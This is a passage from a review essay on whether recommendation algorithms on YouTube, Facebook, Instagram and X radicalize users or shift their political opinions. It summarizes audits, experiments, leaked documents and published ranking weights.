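| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

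For a third of the participants in these last cases, or 1.0% of the sample, the path ended at an extremist channel. Chen and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound, partly because the extension did not cover phones. A rate of 1% would mean a million people for every 100 million viewers. But the definition requires only one click, and watching one extremist video in five months falls far short of radicalization.

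### The recommender's pull and the viewer's choices

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares what real people watched with what they would have watched if they had followed only recommendations, which neither sock puppets nor browsing records can show. The study used the 2021 and 2022 viewing histories of 125 people, most of them viewers of far-right channels. Four logged-in bots played the first 60 videos of each history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then played the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

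Suppose the bot that copies the real person averages 0.20 on a scale of partisanship and the bot that takes the top recommendation averages 0.12. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.08 to the person's own preferences. If recommendations were pulling people towards extremes, the second bot would average higher than the first.

The gap was positive for all three rules, though small for viewers of centrist news. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video in the first half of the history, so 30 such videos added 0.06 to 0.09. The heaviest far-right viewers would have seen more moderate videos if they had followed YouTube's recommendations. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news, and far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 videos. They stayed longer on the homepage, especially for bots with a long far-right history.

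This is the strongest evidence against the rabbit hole hypothesis, but its measure of preference has a weakness. A real person's history includes videos that YouTube recommended, so the comparison doesn't show what people would watch if they had never received recommendations. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own. It measures how the recommender affected people with the preferences they had in 2021 and 2022, not how they developed those preferences.

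Recommendations can lead test accounts towards extreme channels, yet few viewers end up there. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) offers an explanation based on the difference between what a system recommends and what people choose to watch. In a hypothetical sidebar of 20 videos, one of them extreme, an account that clicks at random plays the extreme video 5% of the time. If viewers choose videos in proportion to how attractive they find them, a viewer who finds the extreme video a tenth as attractive as each of the others plays it about 0.5% of the time, and one who finds it ten times as attractive plays it about 34% of the time. An audit using random clicks and a study of real viewers could therefore report different rates for the same sidebar and both be correct.

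One simulation had 600 users, 600 items and a recommender that suggested what similar users had chosen. When users who started with one far-right item clicked at random, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. When users followed their tastes, they chose extreme items no more often than they would have if they had picked from the whole catalogue without a recommender. The results differed because extreme items appealed to few people, and the same would happen with any other niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry.

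Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present the model only as proof that the two findings can be compatible. They tried one set of parameters and kept the model's users' tastes fixed, so it leaves out the preference shifts that critics worry about most. Chen and colleagues' records do fit the explanation. When people watched an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations on screen were for alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74% of the recommendations they clicked. Viewers of mainstream news and other videos almost never followed such a recommendation.

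### Opinions after slanted recommendations

People can watch a video without believing it, so Liu and colleagues built a site that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments between 2021 and 2024. In the first three, on gun control or the minimum wage, participants began with one video and then repeatedly chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations. Some saw two recommendations from each political side, while others saw three from the same side as the video they had just watched. Participants watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average, and answered questions about the policy a week before and immediately after.

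Compared with balanced recommendations, slanted recommendations led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives to choose them 12 points less often. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points.

Opinions hardly changed. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. Both exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The survey could measure a change in opinion, since it showed slight persuasion from the first video itself among moderates with slanted recommendations.

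The fourth experiment directly tested the "rabbit hole" effect. Its 1,032 participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The escalation made no detectable difference to their opinions.

These results make it unlikely that half an hour of one-sided recommendations shifts the average viewer far on a familiar issue. The session was short compared with years of YouTube use but long for this kind of research. In the comparable experiments that Liu and colleagues reviewed, the median exposure was 101 seconds. Repetition over months might still have an effect, and so might personalization, which the site did not imitate. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines, and opinions may be easier to change on questions people have thought about less.

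The experiments could also have missed a susceptible minority like the 2% of users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to single out. If 2% of participants had moved by half the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have shifted by 0.01, half the smallest change the experiments could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, political interest or YouTube use, but a group this small need not share any of those traits.

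Recommendations may also affect politics by influencing the people who make videos. *The cultural ecology of social media* argues that political creators compete for attention within like-minded communities, where being provocative may help them get it. Comparisons between viewers would miss this effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that in their experiments they treated the supply of videos as fixed, as nearly all research on YouTube does.

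### The system before 2019

In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. The company claimed that this halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation through recommendations. It also claimed that people spent 70% less time watching such content when it was recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently checked these figures against viewing records.

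Most of the reassuring evidence dates from after the change. Chen and colleagues' records, the counterfactual bots and the recommendations that Liu and colleagues collected all come from the later system, so they cannot refute a claim made in 2018. Liu and colleagues partly address this by making recommendations more slanted than YouTube's own, but they could not recreate the old system's personalized suggestions. Direct evidence from before 2019 comes mainly from the commenters, who did migrate towards the alt-right, and the browsing histories, which showed no escalation within a sitting. Neither source includes the recommendations that individual viewers saw.

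Chen and colleagues' finding about resentment is also harder to interpret because they measured resentment in late 2018, when some participants might already have spent years watching recommended videos. People whom the old system had drawn in would look, in the 2020 data, like resentful subscribers who had sought out extremist channels on their own. Tufekci's account may therefore have been right about some viewers in 2018, but researchers can no longer run the test that would settle the question.

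### Audits since 2025

Audits have since become harder because YouTube no longer provides the data access that made many of the earlier ones possible (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025). Researchers can still use automated browsers. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), for example, browsers visit 20 news articles on other sites and then return to YouTube's homepage to test whether reading elsewhere changes the recommendations.

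Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026), in *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, analysed more than 12,000 automated sessions from the French presidential campaign of early 2022. Each session began without a viewing history, opened a random video in YouTube's French news section and let autoplay choose four more. Among politicians' channels, those of the far left and far right received almost all the recommendations. They dominate in both sets of figures the paper reports, although the totals are hard to reconcile. The paper counts 444,116 recommendations for far-left figures, but only about 303,000 for all YouTube-native creators, the category in which it includes them. Its statistical models use far lower numbers, about 88,000 for the far left and 15,000 for the far right, compared with 1,019 for the moderate left, centre and right together.

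They dominated from the first video and gained only slightly after that, so the pattern is not a rabbit hole. It may not be amplification either, because Figeac and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with the videos available. Only five of the 1,000 most recommended sources belonged to the moderate left and two to the centre, perhaps because these parties posted little that people watched. The labels also describe parties rather than videos, so a speech by the presidential candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon counts as far left whatever he says in it.

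Two audits from 2025 examined Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that views, likes and comments rose sharply after the first recommendation and then levelled off, while the content drifted away from politically sensitive subjects. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared still images from successive videos and automatic captions of those images. They also found that topics drifted, and that chains starting from political subjects behaved differently from chains starting from general ones. A drift towards popular, less political videos is nearly the opposite of what Tufekci described. But popularity and topic don't measure how extreme a video is, and YouTube could still recommend more extreme videos to a viewer who keeps choosing political ones.

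## Facebook and Instagram: experiments on mood and politics

Researchers who study YouTube have had to do so from outside, using bots, browser extensions and an imitation site. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can change the real feeds of randomly chosen users. Three Facebook researchers wrote in 2014 that the company ran more than a thousand experiments a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook experiment becomes a debate over power and consent* (2014). The company publishes few of them. One published experiment tested whether a feed can alter people's moods, and several later ones tested whether it alters their politics.

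### Hidden posts and mood

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described the test in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Kramer was a data scientist at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock worked on the study at Cornell University. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word, and negative if it contained at least one negative word. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the feed loaded. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. Users could still find the hidden posts on their friends' own pages.

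The researchers then counted the emotional words in participants' own posts. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 percentage points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The New York Times reported Kramer's summary that people wrote about one fewer emotional word per thousand. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the group with fewer positive posts would have written less positively than a random person from its control group 50.6% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

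The effect on how much people wrote was easier to see. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer than theirs.

Word counts are an indirect measure of mood. Software that looks for single words counts "not happy" as positive, and a person who sees gloomy posts may hold back a cheerful one out of tact. Kramer and his colleagues argued that imitation alone could not explain the results, because hiding posts of one kind, positive or negative, also made people write more words of the other kind. But these were the weakest effects they found, at 0.001 and 0.008 SD. The experiment is good evidence that a feed slightly changes what people write, and weaker evidence that it changes how they feel. The effects were small, but the researchers pointed out that at Facebook's scale in early 2013, even an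 effect of 0.001 SD would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The outcry in June 2014 was mostly about consent. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but the Los Angeles Times cited a Forbes report that the company's terms did not mention research until four months after the experiment. A Facebook spokesman called the idea that it had done research without permission "complete fiction". American rules on research with human subjects usually require consent and a chance to opt out, but they did not bind Facebook, a private company. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project was outside its remit because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, defended the decision to publish as the journal's editor-in-chief, but called the lack of consent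 "a matter of concern". A privacy group complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and British and Irish regulators made inquiries. Kramer apologized for the anxiety the paper had caused and, according to Lorenzetti (2014) in *Facebook legally toys with users' emotions in the name of science*, conceded that the paper's benefits might not have justified that anxiety.

A tiny average effect does not answer the complaint. The law professor James Grimmelmann pointed out that nobody knew whether any participant had died by suicide, and the experiment could not have detected this. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, notes that the scandal may have helped lead to an ethics review process at Facebook. It also reports the suspicion that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them.

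### "Meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the "meaningful social interactions" ranking in January 2018, he expected people to spend less time on the site. Documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked to the Wall Street Journal in 2021 show how the ranking scored interactions. An emoji reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, counted five times as much as a like, and so did a reshare without added text. A substantial comment or a reshare with added text counted 30 times as much as a like. Facebook also multiplied these scores by factors that depended on how close the two people interacting were.

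Company researchers reported misinformation in viral posts, and also that political parties in Europe had complained that the change pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. The parties had an interest in blaming the algorithm.

In 2020 Facebook stopped using predictions of long reshare chains to boost posts about politics and health. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce the interactions score. In September 2020 the company also cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, after its data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation and low-quality news. According to the Washington Post, they found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were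 as active as before.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. Zuckerberg added that it would make no sense to promote anger for profit, because advertisers do not want to appear beside angry posts. Facebook was right about the timing, but it was answering a broader accusation than the documents support. The documents are evidence that the score rewarded divisive posts and that the company knew this. The leaked research did not settle whether those posts changed the people who read them.

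### Three changed feeds in 2020

Meta and a group of outside academics tested the effect on readers during the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited adults through invitations at the top of their feeds, obtained informed consent, and changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants for about three months. In the experiment on like-minded sources, the changes lasted from 24 September to 23 December. The researchers planned to stop early if participants' welfare changed much more than expected. In other parts of the project, they removed political advertisements or had people deactivate their accounts. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024) reports the deactivation experiment.

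Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. The samples were about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), the same team removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds. That experiment drew on 193,880 consenting users, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users. They moved posts from friends, pages and groups on a user's own political side as far down the feed as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

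| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from the other side | Time spent, compared with usual feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 21% less |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 5% less |
| Like-minded sources moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% | No measurable change |

The chronological feed cut the time users spent on Instagram by 11%. Some of that time went to other platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports increases of about two hours on TikTok and more than five hours on YouTube over the whole study.

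The chronological feed also provides a baseline for measuring amplification. Compared with that feed, Facebook's usual ranking nearly doubled the share of uncivil posts people saw, but reduced the share of posts from untrustworthy sources from about 4.5% to 2.6%.

Removing reshares cut political news from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5% and reduced posts from untrustworthy sources by about a third. It also lowered people's scores on questions about recent news by about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because reshares carry accurate reports as well as false ones.

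Moving like-minded sources down the feed meant that participants saw 92 posts from them on a typical day instead of 143. Posts from politically mixed sources increased more than posts from opposing sources. When participants saw a post from their own side, they were more likely to comment on it or share it than people with the usual feed. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what participants saw.

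None of the three experiments found a significant effect on affective polarization or on the other main political attitudes they measured. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) compared the results and put the 95% confidence intervals for affective polarization at about 0.03 SD on either side of zero. He cited a rise in American affective polarization from about 25 points in 1978 to 50 in 2020, or 1.08 SD. On the same 100-point scale, 0.03 SD is about 0.7 points.

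Nyhan and colleagues examined eight main outcomes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for how closely votes and opinions of candidates followed ideology, was 0.056 SD towards more partisan choices, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would predict. None of the eight was significant after correction for the number of tests, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all of them. They also looked for susceptible groups by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and earlier exposure, and none of 272 comparisons was significant.

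A later study from the same collaboration removed untrustworthy sources from users' feeds and also detected no shift in beliefs, according to *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney. Most users had seen little content from such sources to begin with. The commentator, who studies misinformation, calls the work rigorous but warns that platforms may use it to exonerate themselves.

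### Emergency measures and Meta's role

Meta changed the "usual ranking" during the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, it introduced 63 temporary changes, known as "break glass" measures, to limit the spread of false claims of election fraud, and these were in place for more than half of the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues had not taken the measures into account. University College Dublin, where one of the critics works, reports that misinformation received at least 24% fewer views under the emergency ranking and that Meta had withdrawn it by March 2021.

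The objection matters most for the finding that ranking suppresses unreliable sources. If the measures cut posts from such sources by 24% in ranked feeds and did not affect chronological ones, these posts would have made up about 3.4% of the feed under ordinary ranking, still less than the 4.5% in the chronological feed. Only a cut of more than about 40% would have reversed the result. Nobody outside Meta can do this calculation properly, because the company has disclosed little about what each measure did. *Science*, which published the study, printed the criticism with an editorial, "Context matters in social media". Guess and colleagues stand by their results and note that they presented them more cautiously than Meta did, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024).

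Random assignment still makes the comparison of attitudes fair, because both groups lived through the same weeks. Neither ended up more polarized than the other. But Facebook was unusually restrained during those weeks, and a chronological feed might have made more difference if it had been compared with the 2018 ranking.

Another concern is that Meta paid for the research and supplied 12 of the co-authors of the chronological-feed study, though Courthouse News reports that it had no right to approve the paper before publication. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their analyses before seeing the data and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe it, judged the studies rigorous and ethical. But he also concluded, as Iyer recounts, that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. This gives more reason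 to doubt that the researchers asked the most awkward questions than to distrust their answers. Other researchers can seldom check the work because, as *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) points out, such partnerships are rare and platforms choose their partners. The paper proposes running experiments on open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and test feeds without the company's permission.

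### How much three months can reveal

It is difficult to change anyone's mind during a presidential election. Americans were hearing about politics from television, friends and the rest of the internet, while political posts made up about 14% of participants' Facebook feeds. Nyhan and colleagues give this as one possible reason for their results. For ethical reasons, they also chose to reduce one-sided content instead of adding more, which might have had a stronger effect.

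Participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds, so the posts in a chronological feed often came from people the algorithm was still influencing. The political scientist Munger expects the main effects to be on people who produce content, who had no reason to change their behaviour for a few thousand users. If every feed had dropped reshares in 2020, parties like the Polish one might have written different posts, and the effect on readers could have been larger than the experiment found, or of a different kind.

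The precision of the results is less impressive given how short the experiments were. American polarization has risen by an average of about 0.026 SD a year since 1978, so six weeks at that rate adds 0.003 SD, a tenth of the margin of error. Cunningham puts the average exposure before the surveys at about a month and a half, although Nyhan and colleagues' post-election surveys took place between six and thirteen weeks in. In *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023), Eckles, a former Facebook researcher, predicted before seeing the results that every effect on attitudes would be 0.02 SD or smaller and would be hard for the experiments to detect.

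Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media on polarization would be 10 or 20 times what these experiments could measure, after accounting for years of use, other platforms and effects on friends. If the true effect in the experiments were 0.03 SD, the total would be 0.3 to 0.6 SD, a large part of the historical rise. He still doubts that social media caused most of it. Polarization had been growing for two decades before these platforms existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Other countries with as much social media show no consistent increase. These comparisons are imperfect because countries differ in many ways, but they cover decades rather than the few weeks of the experiments.

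In the 2020 experiments, removing algorithmic ranking, reshares or a third of like-minded posts for about three months did not measurably change the politics of the people whose feeds changed. The same features may already have influenced them, however. Most participants had used Facebook for years, and the old feed may have partly shaped the pages they followed and the opinions they held in September 2020. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and longer-standing users, but this is weak evidence against earlier influence because even the newer users were not new to social media. Turning a ranking system off may not reverse the effects of turning it on, and a later experiment on X found this kind of asymmetry.

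## X's feed and its users' political opinions

The experiment that found this asymmetry was run on X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. X suits this kind of research because its users can choose between two feeds. "For You", the default, is algorithmic, and "Following" was chronological during the studies described here. Outside researchers can compare the two feeds, or pay people to use one of them, without the company's cooperation. X has also published much of its ranking code, so outsiders can check which factors raise a post's ranking.

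### How X scores a post

When a user opens the For You feed, X gathers a few thousand recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the platform. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X released in August 2026, describes the next steps. A model that X describes as based on Grok, a language model from Musk's company xAI, makes about 60 predictions for each post. They include the chances that the user will like the post, reply to it, mute its author or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend looking at it. The code combines the predictions into one weighted score, then cuts the score by a quarter for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and lowers it for an author's second and later posts. It keeps 50 posts and shows the user 35 of them.

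Twitter first published its ranking weights in 2023. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply counted 75 if the post's author then engaged with it, according to Partridge (2026), in *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026*. Such figures go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that the company had already changed the file of weights once since releasing it.

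In January 2026 X published the code of its new Grok-based system, and Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) doubted that the code would help anyone understand how X works. X published the working weights on 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). It has adjusted some of them since. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists the figures for early December in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*.

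| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 | Weight in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

An ordinary reply had a weight of 5 in August, ten times that of a like, down from 27 times in 2023. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude from the August figures that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score.

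The predicted chance of a reply covers every kind of reply, including insults. Suppose a Democratic voter has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With the August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for an ordinary reply, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.075. A post by a Republican senator she doesn't follow has only a 0.5% chance of a like, but a 4% chance that she will reply to tell him he is wrong. It scores 0.5 × 0.005 + 5 × 0.04 = 0.2025, or about 0.15 after the reduction for accounts she doesn't follow, which is twice the photo's score. A predicted tap on "not interested" lowers a post's score. If the model also predicted a 0.24% chance that she would tap it on the senator's post, the two posts would score about the same.

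Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged the problem in August 2026, writing that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content" (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). As a remedy, X had begun in July to boost posts from mutual follows (users who follow each other), as reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). The reply weight for an original post from a mutual follow rises from 5 to 20, which would double the score of the holiday photo and bring it level with the senator's post.

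Bier said this had reduced "ragebait", posts that provoke people into responding, roughly tenfold, but gave no data. Bier also called the change a 15-fold boost, but the August code adds 15 to the weight, which makes it four times as large. X has since begun to label posts that push people to reply. Under its code, predicted replies to a labelled post earn no points, but Mick could not confirm that X has turned this rule on, because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it has, the label may miss posts that enrage people without asking for a response.

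### What the feed promotes

The code contains the weights, but it does not show which posts people see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied this in February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the first ten from a chronological feed. Each user then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets in random order.

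Milli and colleagues found that X's algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. The tweets it selected made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about their political opponents and 0.08 SD better about their own side than tweets from the chronological feed did. When users were asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones shown, they rated the algorithm's selections 0.06 SD higher overall than the chronological feed's, but rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower.

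This is good evidence that ranking by engagement can pick political posts that people would rather not see, because the same people judged both selections. It also explains how a company could believe its users are content, since the average over all topics did improve. However, the answers only measure reactions to single tweets, and someone who feels hostile after reading one may soon forget it.

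Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the values they said they held. The users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and a browser extension recorded their For You and Following feeds in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts they followed tended to reflect their values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. This conflict occurred among supporters of both parties, but more among Democrats.

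The researchers trace the conflict to replies. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their views, but they often replied to posts that did not. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, so they could distort the feed this much only if the algorithm gave them extra weight, as the published code does. The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), makes the broader claim that people engage more with content they disagree with. But Epstein told 404 Media that the mismatch was clear only for replies. The researchers also argue, in an article for the technology site Stuff, that people comment more often on posts they disagree with.

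This study was observational, so it cannot prove that replying caused the mismatch. Epstein accepts that X may carry more right-wing posts, which would clash with many Democrats' values even if they never replied to anything. Some users may also welcome posts that clash with their values, because they think it important to hear opponents and answer them. Epstein warns that a feed matched to each user's values could become an echo chamber.

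Twitter's feed tilted to the right before Musk bought the company. Twitter's own researchers found in a large randomized experiment that the algorithmic feed amplified right-leaning politicians and news outlets more than left-leaning ones. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) ran 20 automated accounts during the autumn 2022 midterm elections, before most of Musk's changes, and got usable data from 18. The accounts followed people but never liked or posted anything. The algorithm moved the feed slightly to the right for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts alike, but the choice of accounts to follow affected the feed's political slant more than the algorithm did.

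*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger audit from the presidential election two years later. The language model GPT-4o controlled 1,120 accounts between 5 and 28 November 2024. The researchers wrote 14 personas from census and polling data, each with an age, a home town and a political outlook, and gave each persona 80 accounts. Every account browsed each feed four times a day for about ten minutes, while the model decided whether the persona would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. The table gives the share of each kind of post in the Following feed and the relative change in For You.

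| Posts | Share of Following feed | Change in For You, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Setting groups against each other | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

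\* Not distinguishable from no change.

Right-leaning posts rose from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%, and toxic ones from 3.9% to about 5.4%. The algorithm amplified right-leaning posts by similar amounts for both political camps, so it was not just showing people more of what they agreed with. The extra toxic posts went to the left-leaning accounts, which fits Epstein and colleagues' finding about Democrats. There is one possible reason in the public code, but the usual cycle of angry replies can't explain the pattern because Morosini and colleagues did not let their accounts write replies.

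The researchers used new accounts and encouraged the model to act on at least one post in five. Someone who had used the platform for ten years might get a different feed. The data also cover only election day and the weeks after Donald Trump's victory, when right-leaning posts may have been especially popular. The researchers compared whole feeds, and For You draws on a wider pool of posts than Following does, so their percentages include the effects of both adding strangers' posts and ranking.

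### Seven weeks on a different feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested for a lasting change of opinion, which none of these audits did. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month for an experiment in the summer of 2023. In a first survey, 76% said they normally used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and complete a second survey, on average seven weeks later. 4,965 people did.

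This amounted to two experiments at once. Of the people who normally used the chronological feed, 580 switched to the algorithmic one and 626 stayed. Of those who normally used the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched to the chronological one and 1,918 stayed.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
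| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Republican issues among policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the weight people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points. It raised the share who considered the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and the share without a positive view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky, by 7.4 points. Gauthier and colleagues' combined index of all the questions on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow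 a bell curve, a shift of that size would make a person at the middle of the group more conservative than about 55% of it.

The algorithm did not change which party people identified with, or how warmly they felt towards each side. The combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization moved by a negligible 0.004 SD. Life satisfaction did not change measurably either. People can evidently adopt a party's view of a news story without feeling closer to that party. Opinions on a court case or a foreign leader are probably easier to shift in seven weeks than loyalties built over decades.

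Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect of switching it on. The index of opinions rose by 0.017 SD, a slight shift toward conservative opinions. A full reversal would have lowered it by about 0.12 SD, and the published figures imply a margin of error of only about 0.04 SD. The finding agrees with the null results on Facebook and Instagram, where researchers also took the algorithm away from people who were used to it.

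### Accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues think that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts, which they then follow. Volunteers ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, and a language model sorted the posts by politics and type of account. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organizations wrote 11.3%, compared with 26.7%. Liberal posts still made up 33.0% of the algorithmic feed, almost twice the conservative share, partly because 46% of the sample were Democrats and only 21% were Republicans.

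People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists. The switch did not change how much they followed liberal accounts or news outlets. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't remove all of its influence, because users still follow the accounts it led them to and believe they chose those accounts themselves.

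The levels in the table fit this account. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. Among new switchers, 40.9% did not view Zelensky positively, compared with 41.0% of long-term users and 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because long-term users had not originally been assigned to the algorithmic feed at random.

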